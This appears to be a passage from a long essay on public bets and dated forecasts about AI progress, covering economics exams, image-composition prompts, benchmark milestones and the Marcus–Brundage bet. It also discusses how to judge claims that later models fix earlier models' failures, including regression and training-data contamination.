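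A third exam makes that older result look even stranger. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave the chatbot a standardized test for students finishing an introductory course. It ranked in the 91st percentile in microeconomics and the 99th in macroeconomics. Within a few months, then, ChatGPT's results in economics ranged from complete failure to a D to scores above those of most students, depending on who set the questions.

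Anyone who stops at the textbook lesson will get Landsburg's questions wrong. In one of them, a monopoly sells apples and competing growers sell pears at the same price. You like both fruits equally and have to decide which to buy if you care about society as a whole. The right answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than an extra apple costs to grow, while the price of a pear equals its cost, so at equal prices the apple uses up fewer resources. GPT-4 had the relevant facts about monopolies but wrongly chose the pear because competitive markets are efficient.

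In another question, 100 identical people wait in line every day for cheap raspberries, and the government starts giving them free coffee. Each cup costs $1 and is worth 75 cents to the drinker. GPT-4 subtracted the value from the cost and calculated a loss of $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee makes the line more attractive, and more people join until the longer wait cancels out the coffee's value. François Chollet's theory of stored templates predicts mistakes like these. GPT-4 matched each question to a type of problem and filled in the standard solution, which didn't apply.

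The grading differed as well. Caplan gave GPT-4 3 points out of 10 for a wrong answer that contained some right ideas. Landsburg gave it none for correctly calculating a monopolist's profit, since his students should know how to do that before they enroll. He also gave it a zero for writing that oil companies are more likely to be colluding if demand for gasoline barely responds to price. He reasoned that a successful cartel would already have raised prices until demand did respond. When a reader defended GPT-4's answer, Landsburg agreed that unresponsive demand gives companies more of an incentive to collude, which was roughly what GPT-4 had written. A more lenient grader could have given GPT-4 a few more points, but not nearly enough to pass.

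The results in the spring of 2023 would not have favored Barnett if he had bet on Landsburg's finals. His bet with Caplan tested whether an AI could answer the kind of question Caplan asks, which is a much narrower question than whether AI fandom was "a mass hysteria", as Caplan had called it. Caplan nevertheless gave up the larger claim too, and called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule. This was consistent, because he had used the D as evidence for his general view and could hardly ignore the A.

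### Five prompts in three years

Scott Alexander's bet with his reader Vitor about image generators had narrower terms and a slower ending. Alexander needed a model that could draw at least three of five scenes correctly, with ten attempts at each, by June 2025. Besides the farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, the scenes were:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
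- a factory, painted in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space, as a 3D render

The stake was $100. The terms Alexander published in September 2022 didn't mention a judge, but his *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives a fuller version, in which Gwern would settle any disagreement between the two bettors.

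In June 2022 the best model available to the bettors, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, failed all five prompts. It usually drew the right objects but mixed up their relations, for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed three of the prompts (the cat, the llama and the basketball) and that he had won. He had used robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw people.

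Many of Alexander's readers disagreed, and Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate AI output, offered to settle it. Its ten raters found that only the cat clearly passed. They split evenly over the llama, which had a globe-like shape on its rear that might have been a bell. None of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge also asked people who didn't know the prompts to guess them from the pictures, and none of the published guesses mentioned a farmer, lipstick or a bell on a tail. Alexander had known what each picture was supposed to show, which makes it easy to interpret the globe as a bell.

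Surge's results also weakened Alexander's claim of rapid progress. In a blind comparison of Imagen and DALL-E 2, people preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts. Surge described its staff as AI optimists and expected Alexander to win eventually, so it had no obvious bias toward Vitor. Alexander accepted the verdict of 1 out of 5 and agreed to wait.

In January 2024 Surge AI tried again with DALL-E 3, which passed two prompts. The raters accepted nine of its ten cat pictures and two of its ten farmer pictures. They rejected all 30 of its pictures for the other prompts, although two of the astronaut pictures came close. They also rejected all 50 pictures from Midjourney, a rival model.

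Forecasters had expected a win by then. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 people, and Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets. Those probabilities have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Some of the forecasters blamed Edwin Chen, who ran Surge and had the final say on that question. But strict judging can't easily explain the failure of a picture with no bell anywhere near the tail.

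By December 2024, Alexander thought Google's Imagen 3 had drawn three of the five scenes correctly, which would have been enough to win. He couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he left the bet open. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The basketball still looked a bit orange, but Gwern attributed that to the yellow tint of the whole picture.

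Alexander won the bet, but he had originally expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research", and they took three years. The evidence is mixed on whether solving them required a new kind of system. Alexander had guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problems, while his critics thought it would take something beyond language models. OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generation into the language model itself, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate image model of a different type. This fits Alexander's guess better than his critics', but it also means OpenAI did more than make DALL-E 2 bigger.

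Vitor had claimed that truly solving the problem is as hard as building complete AI. GPT-4o is plainly not complete AI, so either Vitor was wrong or drawing those five scenes doesn't count as truly solving the problem. The bet's terms gave no way to tell which.

### Whether published prompts were the reason

Marcus called it a "stupid bet" because developers who know about any specific test or problem can produce training pictures that resemble it. He separately denied that GPT-4o had mastered composition, and the evidence for that claim is much better.

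Publishing the prompts in June 2022 was not enough by itself for models to pass them. About a year and a half later, Midjourney failed all of them and DALL-E 3 failed three. OpenAI could have trained specifically on the prompts after that, but it had little apparent reason to do so over a $100 bet between a blogger and a reader. GPT-4o also passed a new prompt that Marcus wrote, with a scientist, a frisbee and a basketball.

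Marcus replied that GPT-4o did well on prompts people had discussed publicly and worse on those they hadn't. This comparison isn't fair, because his new prompts were also harder. The llama scene has about three details to get right: the child on the llama, the bell on the tail and the desert. His scene of five characters on a stage has at least seven, including their order from left to right. If a model gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently, it will draw the first scene correctly 73% of the time and the second only 48% of the time, even if neither was in its training data. His prompts also included more unusual details, such as bicycles without wheels, which few photographs show.

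Alexander gave better evidence for Marcus's position than Marcus did. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and, on its shoulder, a raven holding a key. Most of these details came from prompts it had just passed, but it still made mistakes. A system that can draw each part but not all of them together has not mastered composition, wherever it learned the parts. Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once. He acknowledged that the model has the description in front of it the whole time, and that he couldn't prove his explanation.

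To test the contamination claim, someone could write ten new prompts with the same structure as each published one, such as "an oil painting of a nurse in a bakery looking at a goat wearing a bow tie." Raters would then score all the images without knowing which came from new prompts. If Marcus is right, images from the published prompts should score much higher. If the two groups score about the same, the model learned something general, even if it still fails on longer scenes. This test would not settle his prediction about finding counterexamples at the end of 2027, because that prediction concerns mastery.

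### Seven milestones

Matthew Barnett had taken the other side of a similar bet less than a year before he challenged Caplan. In April 2022, a LessWrong post put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur before January 1, 2026.

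| Milestone | Where it stood on January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, but no model had clearly passed every subject |
| A training run using over $10^{30}$ operations, or computing worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Not clearly reached |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | Reached in May 2024 |
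| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in the APPS test, counting only first answers | No published score seems to qualify |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Not reached |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Not shown, since Tesla's crash figures leave out mistakes that drivers prevented |

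A mathematics version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to pass 90% on MATH, by choosing among 256 attempts at each problem. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% with a single attempt in September 2024. The MATH and olympiad results met two of the bet's milestones, so Barnett and Besiroglu lost about five months before the deadline.

Barnett and Besiroglu had paid long before that. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the bet at even stakes of $500. Another user, Nathan Helm-Burger, took a version that runs to 2030, risking $1,500 against their $500. In June 2022 Google's model Minerva scored about 50% on MATH, where the previous record was 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the test and found that many of its supposedly difficult problems needed only routine calculation. The old record had also come from a version of GPT-2, since nobody had bothered to train a larger model for the test. He lowered his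 estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. By November he expected to lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on December 23.

Neither of them had to concede, since none of the seven milestones had clearly occurred. Barnett thought that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality, and errors in the MMLU benchmark might have given him one. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they checked, so a model that knew virology perfectly could still miss the 80% mark. The bettors conceded because they were trying to find out who was right about AI progress, and by 2023 they no longer doubted the answer.

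Their retreat also shows how little a list of tests can reveal about the forecasters who choose it. Barnett wrote afterward that he was shocked by his poor reasoning on almost every item. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so 80% was less impressive than it sounded. Computing power for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, which would have led to a billion-dollar run by the deadline if the trend had continued. The 100,000 miles in the driving test was well below what most people drive in their lives. He still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. In the comments on the offer, one person predicted that all seven tests would be met by 2024, and another, who worked on robots, predicted that none would be met by 2026. Neither had bet money, and both were wrong.

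Some readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the post it responded to. A person who thinks there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI within seven years needn't think there is a 50% chance of two milestones within four. Barnett replied that the milestones were far easier than dangerous AI, so anyone who expected dangerous AI should be confident of the milestones. The 2030 version was an even weaker statement of belief. A bettor who risks $500 to win $1,500 needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and when Barnett took the bet, he said he expected to lose.

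Barnett had chosen benchmarks because people who otherwise disagreed could agree that AI would do well on them first. That made the bet easy to accept but limited what the result could show. Barnett doubted that AI would transform the world soon, partly because of obstacles such as regulation and war, and MATH scores are weak evidence about those. After conceding, he said that his median date for AI scoring very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI radically transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. The second change is large, but he wrote that his basic model was the same.

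Besiroglu did better in a later bet, whose terms were much closer to what the two sides disagreed about. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, bet him that by 2030 AI would not be able to write mathematics papers that Litt judged comparable to the best few of 2025. The AI would have to work without human help, at a cost similar to that of human experts. Litt gave him three-to-one odds, which makes sense only for someone more than 75% sure of winning. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded. His loss can't be attributed to an easy benchmark, because the bet was on the work that mathematicians do and he was the judge.

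## Bets and dated forecasts that are still open

Daniel Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu could have run until 2030, but Litt conceded. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI had to produce number theory papers good enough for the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most selective mathematics journals, using at most $100,000 of computing for each. Three months after Litt conceded, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. That proof would not have settled the bet, which ruled out human help, but it makes the concession look sound.

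A smaller bet on the same subject is formally still open. Michael Druggan wins $1,000 from another user of the social network X if Litt says on December 31, 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research, and pays that user if Litt says it hasn't. Litt has already conceded to Besiroglu, so he is very unlikely to say it hasn't.

The other open bets are harder to predict. In the best known, agreed on December 30, 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The loser will donate to a charity the winner picks, giving $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage.

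### The terms and the odds

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage drew the tasks from two earlier essays by Marcus and left out any that need a robot. By their count, ordinary adults could do four of the tasks, two require an expert, and four would be hard even for the most capable people alive. A panel that both men accept will judge the results. Judging may take months, so the outcome may not be known until 2028.

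Some of the terms favor Brundage. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Developers may also tailor a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify.

To break even, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning ($20{,}000/22{,}000$). Someone who thought he had a 90% chance could sensibly take Marcus's side. The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident but are almost no evidence of Marcus's beliefs, and a note added to the bet warns readers not to infer those beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right, his expected loss was about $16,000.

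However, Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. This doesn't change the break-even point, because it shrinks Brundage's possible gain and loss in the same proportion. But it means he loses less if he is overconfident, especially if he would be fairly happy with Marcus's choice of charity.

### Seven tasks with something to check

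Two of the tasks test comprehension. An AI must watch a new mainstream film or read a new novel, without seeing any reviews, and then answer questions about the plot, the characters and their motives. For the film, it must also know when to laugh. A fair test would use works released after the model's training and ask people the same questions.

Marzena Karpinska and colleagues did something similar for novels in 2024. They wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about recent books, one true and one false, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. The best model, GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, got 56% of the pairs right, while guessing would get 25%. The reading task is probably Brundage's safest. *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass it by the end of 2025, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that it would do so before 2030.

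There is less evidence on films. In February 2024 Google showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro could use a rough sketch to find a scene in a 44-minute Buster Keaton comedy. But finding a scene is easier than explaining why it's funny, and people have been writing about that film for a century, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

Another task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, on which the best score rose from under 1% to 63% in about six months. If progress continues at a similar rate, this task seems achievable by the end of 2027. But commercial games are much longer, and many require quick reactions, so judges could reasonably ask for more than a high score on ARC-AGI-3.

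Two writing tasks are partly checkable: writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, and writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases. A system with access to a legal database can look up every case it cites, so the many court cases involving AI-fabricated citations don't rule out success on the second task. The bet is about what AI can do with a reasonable effort, not what it does when a lawyer uses it hastily. Writing well enough may be harder than avoiding fabrications. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the obituaries must match those in The New York Times in length and quality, and judges could easily disagree about quality.

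The programming task requires more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, written from a plain-language description or through conversation with a non-expert. Combining existing libraries doesn't count. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that a team of Claude agents had written a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It was about 100,000 lines long, could build the core of the Linux operating system and cost about $20,000, well within the bet's limits. But it failed about 1% of the cases in standard test suites, and Carlini, who is an expert, had designed the tests that guided the agents.

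Taken literally, "bug-free" would rule out most human programmers too. In the handbook *Code Complete*, Steve McConnell estimates that delivered software typically has 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines, or 10 to 250 in a program of this size. AI may already be able to do this task if the judges allow as many bugs as a good professional would leave, but it may never be able to if they allow none.

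The last of the seven tasks is to translate proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a proof checker can verify. The task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, but Ernest Davis, who devised it, agreed to an easier version after Litt raised concerns about the wording. The AI would get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, each relying only on results that are already in formal libraries or that need a limited amount of extra reading, though nobody has set that limit yet.

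The AI has to get all 20 right. A system that succeeds on 90% of such papers would pass only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and it would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance. Still, the task looks much easier than it did in 2024. Mathematicians had been working for a year and a half to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem when, in September 2025, the company Math Inc. reported that its AI system Gauss had done it in three weeks with some guidance from experts.

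### Three tasks that depend on taste

The other three tasks are to produce "Pulitzer-caliber" books, "Oscar-caliber" screenplays and "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

There is some good evidence on the literary quality of short AI passages. In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers with graduate training to compare, blind, imitations of award-winning authors by AI and by other trained writers. The judges strongly preferred the human writing when the AI had only a prompt, but they preferred the AI writing when the researchers had first trained ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The passages were no longer than 450 words, though, and a book also needs a structure that works over hundreds of pages. The task asks for nonfiction too, and prizewinning nonfiction often depends on interviews and years of reporting.

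The panel could judge the book task more fairly by mixing AI manuscripts with unpublished ones by former Pulitzer finalists and reading them all without names. Screenplays would be harder to judge, because the Academy gives its awards to produced films, and a good director can improve an ordinary script.

The Nobel task has changed the most since 2024. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely as important as many discoveries that have won a Nobel Prize. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the judges might not count a proof as a scientific discovery, and Alpöge's guidance was probably more than "little" human involvement. The panel will also have only months to judge whether a discovery mattered, whereas Nobel committees often wait decades.

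### The count so far

In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That seems too low, because the bet is about what is feasible, not what someone has demonstrated. A fair panel would probably accept the novels today and might accept the briefs and obituaries, but that would still leave Brundage far short of eight tasks.

Brundage's main problem is that he can miss only two tasks. Even if AI can do all seven of the more checkable ones, he still needs at least one of the three that depend on taste. If each of the seven has a 95% chance of success and each of the three has a 30% chance, all independently, he wins about 52% of the time. If the seven were each 99% likely, he would still need about a 60% chance on each of the other three to reach his break-even point of 91%. The tasks aren't really independent, because the same judges will rule on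 all of them, and a lenient panel would help him on every task. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone could have justified a 91% chance at the end of 2024. A reader who expected AI to be much smarter than the average person by 2027 told Marcus at the time that the bet was probably a good deal for him.

The bet is still valuable because Marcus agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, a clearer commitment than he has made anywhere else. But the bet covers AI systems of any kind, so if a hybrid system completed eight of the tasks, he could lose and still hold that pure language models are not enough.

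If Marcus wins, the result will be weaker evidence about generality. Almost no one could do eight of the tasks, and an ordinary adult might manage the four easiest. Brundage would lose even if an AI did seven, including the programming and the proofs, though that AI would be more versatile than almost anyone.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, the first of the bet's three years, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this correct. The outcome was still uncertain in September 2025, when a market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year. The forecast was a better test of his views than most of his yearly predictions because five successes by one system would have proved him wrong.

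### Offers that Elon Musk ignored

Four of the ten tasks go back to a bet Marcus offered in 2022, after Musk wrote that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes how Marcus offered $100,000 and other people raised the pool to $500,000. To win, Musk would have needed AI to do three of five tasks: understanding films, understanding novels, writing bug-free code, formalizing proofs and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't reply. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, had offered to host the bet alongside one from 2002 between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The Kurzweil-Kapor bet is still open.

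In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 97% chance that AI would do more than two of the five tasks before 2030. If they are right, Marcus will have been wrong by the terms he wrote himself, but he will owe no money because the bet was not accepted.

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him a second bet in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million. Musk ignored that offer too, but he would almost certainly have lost this one. Marcus made another million-dollar offer in 2026, after Musk moved a similar forecast to the end of 2027, and again got no reply.

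Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, which is a good reason to think that his silence is weak evidence of what he believes. He may not have wanted to give a critic publicity, or he may not have cared. A refusal is stronger evidence of doubt when the person often makes bets, or when the odds are so generous that only someone with serious doubts would turn them down.

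We can learn something about a person from a bet they offer if they could pay and think the other side might accept. A billionaire who rarely answers critics is unlikely to accept, so offering him a bet carries little financial risk. The forecasts on both sides can still be scored without the money. Marcus was right about 2025 and may well be wrong about 2029.

### How long language models will lead

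Some skeptics expect a different kind of system to replace language models. The first forecast of this kind comes due in less than a month. AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. Frankle says it will and Rush says it won't.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that uses a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of a text with the others. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which is the main reason to expect a replacement. The Metaculus question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* stood at 98% yes in November 2025, so Rush, who bet against Transformers, will almost certainly lose.

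The outcome will count against people who thought attention required too much computation to last. It has little bearing on whether language models can reason, because another type of network could also learn to predict text and might have all the weaknesses that Marcus describes. "Transformer-like" is a loose term. Several recent models use attention in some layers and less computationally demanding mechanisms in others, and if one of those were in the lead, Frankle and Rush would have to decide whether it counted as Transformer-like.

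Yann LeCun's forecast is closer to the main dispute. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he predicted that the current language-model paradigm would last three to five years. Within five years, he said, nobody in their right mind would use such models as the central component of an AI system. The date and the bold claim make this a much better forecast than his remark about the heat death of the universe. He will have been wrong if leading products still have a language model at their center in January 2030.

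LeCun's forecast is vague in two ways. If a system combines a language model with a world model trained on video, people could argue about which is central. It is also unclear how much a model can learn from images and sound before it stops being a language model. LeCun could remove most of the doubt by naming a few products now and saying what he expects to find inside their successors. Nearly two years into the forecast, all the leading chatbots and coding agents still run on language models. That counts slightly against him, although he allowed at least three years.

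*2025 in AI predictions* lists a longer-range forecast from Richard Sutton under 2035, quoting him as saying that language models will not remain at the leading edge of AI "for more than a decade". Sutton is an unusual skeptic because he strongly favors general learning methods that improve with more computing power. He objects that language models learn by imitating people rather than from the consequences of their own actions.

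Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, predicts nearly the opposite. He thinks the fundamental ideas are already here (Transformers, larger-scale training on text, reasoning and more kinds of data) and that there will be no new trends beyond them in 2035. If the best systems in 2035 still start by learning to predict human text, Sutton will have been wrong. But developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, which teaches them from the results of what they do. If that stage came to make up most of the training, both men could say they were right, so it would help if they agreed now on how much text prediction would prove Sutton wrong.

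### Bets on the economy

In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy within three years. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, and deBoer would win only if all of them held on February 14, 2029. For example, unemployment could not exceed 18%, and the economy could not be more than 30% smaller or 35% larger than in February 2026.

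Each of the 17 conditions sounds easy to meet, but all of them together are much less likely to hold. If each independently had a 97% chance of holding, all 17 would hold only about 60% of the time. Traders gave deBoer a similar chance, 61%, that February, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60% in *AI and the Economy*.

The weakest condition is that no occupational category in the government's statistics may lose half its jobs. In April, Manifold traders gave it a 71% chance of holding, which would be an upper limit on deBoer's chance of winning. Much depends on what counts as a category. Interpreters and translators have their own, and AI could plausibly halve their numbers without disturbing the rest of the economy. A pandemic or a war could also make deBoer lose, even if AI had no effect. He acknowledged in a comment to Kling that it was hard to find thresholds that only AI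 would break.

Alexander did not accept deBoer's three-year bet and proposed ten years instead, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). The two had not agreed on terms. DeBoer took the proposal as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. But he attributed the extravagant claim, that AI would soon wipe out half of all jobs, to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, not to Alexander.

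In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He therefore has good reason to want the longer bet, particularly since companies take time to adopt what AI can do. But DeBoer's complaint has some basis, because Alexander wrote in 2025 that AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years.

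Kling thought deBoer would probably win over three years, but he expected many or all of the conditions to fail within six to eight years, in which case skepticism would be "the wrong place to stand". A win for deBoer in 2029 would therefore have been weak evidence against people who expect AI to transform the economy in the 2030s. A loss would have counted against him if AI had clearly caused it.

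Other people did agree on an economic bet that August, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They will measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash won't count.

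Moll's side needs more than an 80% chance of winning to expect a profit, and MacAskill's needs more than 20%. Growth that fast would be strong evidence against the view that AI lacks the generality to do most people's work. Slower growth would be much weaker evidence for that view, because regulation, electricity shortages or slow construction could hold the economy back even if the models could do almost anything.

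## How to score the reply that the next model will fix it

Skeptics often publish lists of a language model's mistakes, and proponents reply that the next model will fix them. That reply is also a forecast, so proponents, like skeptics, should say what result would show that they were wrong.

### The argument from past lists

Alexander made the best case for the reply in *My Bet*, in June 2022. He described a cycle in which a company releases a model and someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks it can't do and concludes that they require true intelligence. Within a few months or years, a bigger model of the same kind can do them. The critic then finds slightly harder tasks and draws the same conclusion. Alexander agreed to the bet on image composition because he expected the cycle to continue.

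His argument is about how much a list of failures can tell us. A list should make us more confident that language models have a built-in limit only if we would be more likely to see it when there is a limit than when there isn't. The quantity that matters is

$$\frac{P(\text{list of failures}\mid\text{limit})}{P(\text{list of failures}\mid\text{no limit})}$$

Critics had compiled such lists for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and later models fixed most of the items. If critics can always compile a list, both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1, so a new list should barely change anyone's mind.

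Alexander accepted that this also limits what proponents can conclude. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, would greet you again if you typed "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation. Someone could have fixed that in an ELIZA 2.0 without giving it anything like human intelligence. Alexander therefore allowed that Marcus might be right that GPT was at least one scientific revolution short of true intelligence, and claimed only that the listed failures didn't show it.

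His evidence came from two small retests. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, including one where GPT-2 had added a trophy to two others and got five. The newer model passed between five and seven, depending on how strictly one grades. It scored 4.5 on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 passed all 15 prompts when a LessWrong user tried them in 2023.

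With so few prompts, the doubtful cases matter. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 wrote "Spanish". Alexander thought this was a sensible guess, because Americans don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. He then reworded the prompt to ask about the person's first language, and GPT-3 answered English. He may well be right about this prompt, but a tester who rewords only the prompts that a model fails will tend to find improvement even if the model is no better.

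### Backsliding

Ernest Davis noticed a bigger problem, which Marcus added to his reply. Alexander had retested only examples the older model had failed, so he could see answers get better but not worse. Davis and Marcus therefore reran all 80 of their examples on the newer model and reported the results in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). The success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had gotten worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

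A five-point difference between samples of this size could easily be luck, but the newer model may still have improved. Davis and Marcus wrote that it gave far fewer bizarre answers, and they graded strictly. They failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested a fork, though the rest was fine. They and Alexander got similar answers to a prompt about a lawyer whose only clean clothing is a bathing suit. Alexander gave his half credit, but Davis and Marcus gave theirs none because it added that a court might allow a bathing suit in hot weather.

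Retesting only failures is misleading even if the grading is perfect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 prompts and no chance of passing another 100. On the first run, it passes about 50 prompts and fails about 150. A tester then reruns the same model on the 150 failures. About 50 of these are prompts it has a 50% chance of passing, so it passes about 25, and the tester reports that 17% of the failures are fixed. But if the tester had also rerun the 50 prompts the model passed the first time, the model would have failed about 25 of them, leaving the total at about 50.

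Luck of this kind could explain Alexander's second retest. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of passing each of the six prompts, it would pass at least four on a rerun about a third of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain the GPT-4 result, because a model with the same chance on each prompt would pass all 15 only about once in 33,000 tries. GPT-4 was better at those prompts, although it might have learned the answers from its training data.

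Davis and Marcus also complained that nobody was measuring whether new versions still solved the problems that old ones had solved, but researchers now measure this. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. On a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, the average score rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but the success rate reliably fell on 6% of the problems while reliably rising on 17%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 4.1 points, with reliable gains on 9% of the problems and reliable losses on 15%.

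Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have seen by asking each question only once. Across all their comparisons, 221 answers went from wrong to right and 175 went from right to wrong. A tester who reran only the failures would have reported 221 fixes and missed all 175 losses. Of the 221 apparent fixes, only 120 were on questions where the newer model was reliably better, and ten were on questions where it was reliably worse.

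A model that seems to have improved may have lost about as much as it gained. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that trained itself in several rounds and seemed to improve after the first. On a new exam of 2,340 questions about computer programs, the model after that round failed 37% of the questions it could originally answer and correctly answered about 4% of the ones it originally couldn't. Because it had originally answered only 8% of the exam correctly, the gains and losses nearly offset each other. Later rounds did improve its score on the new exam.

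### Contamination and patches

A model can get reliably better at published prompts without getting better at anything else. Marcus pointed out that OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the data could have included his examples. OpenAI might have collected them along with other web text, or added the right answers on purpose.

Marcus's articles print the wrong answers that models gave, so a model that only copied text would learn to repeat the mistakes. That makes reading the articles on the web a weaker explanation for a later model's correct answers than it seems. But some of the articles also explain the right answer. In one, Marcus and Davis say that you can get a wide table through a door by turning it on its side or taking off its legs.

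Alexander used similar examples to check for deliberate patching, and he concluded that OpenAI hadn't cheated. This was the right kind of test, but he didn't publish the examples or the answers, so readers can't tell how similar the examples were.

A dispute from a few months earlier shows how easily people can mistake luck for patching. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith retried questions that GPT-3 had answered badly in January, such as whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, and got sensible answers. Other answers improved overnight, including one about whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. Smith concluded that OpenAI was paying 40 contractors to write better answers by hand.

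*is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, reports that OpenAI denied this and that Smith then said he had been mistaken. The contractors existed, but they had written and rated examples for an earlier round of training. One reader asked the campfire question several times in a row and got different answers, including that either a match or a bat would do, so the overnight improvements were probably luck. The change since January may have been a real update that OpenAI hadn't announced.

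### Why the bare reply cannot fail

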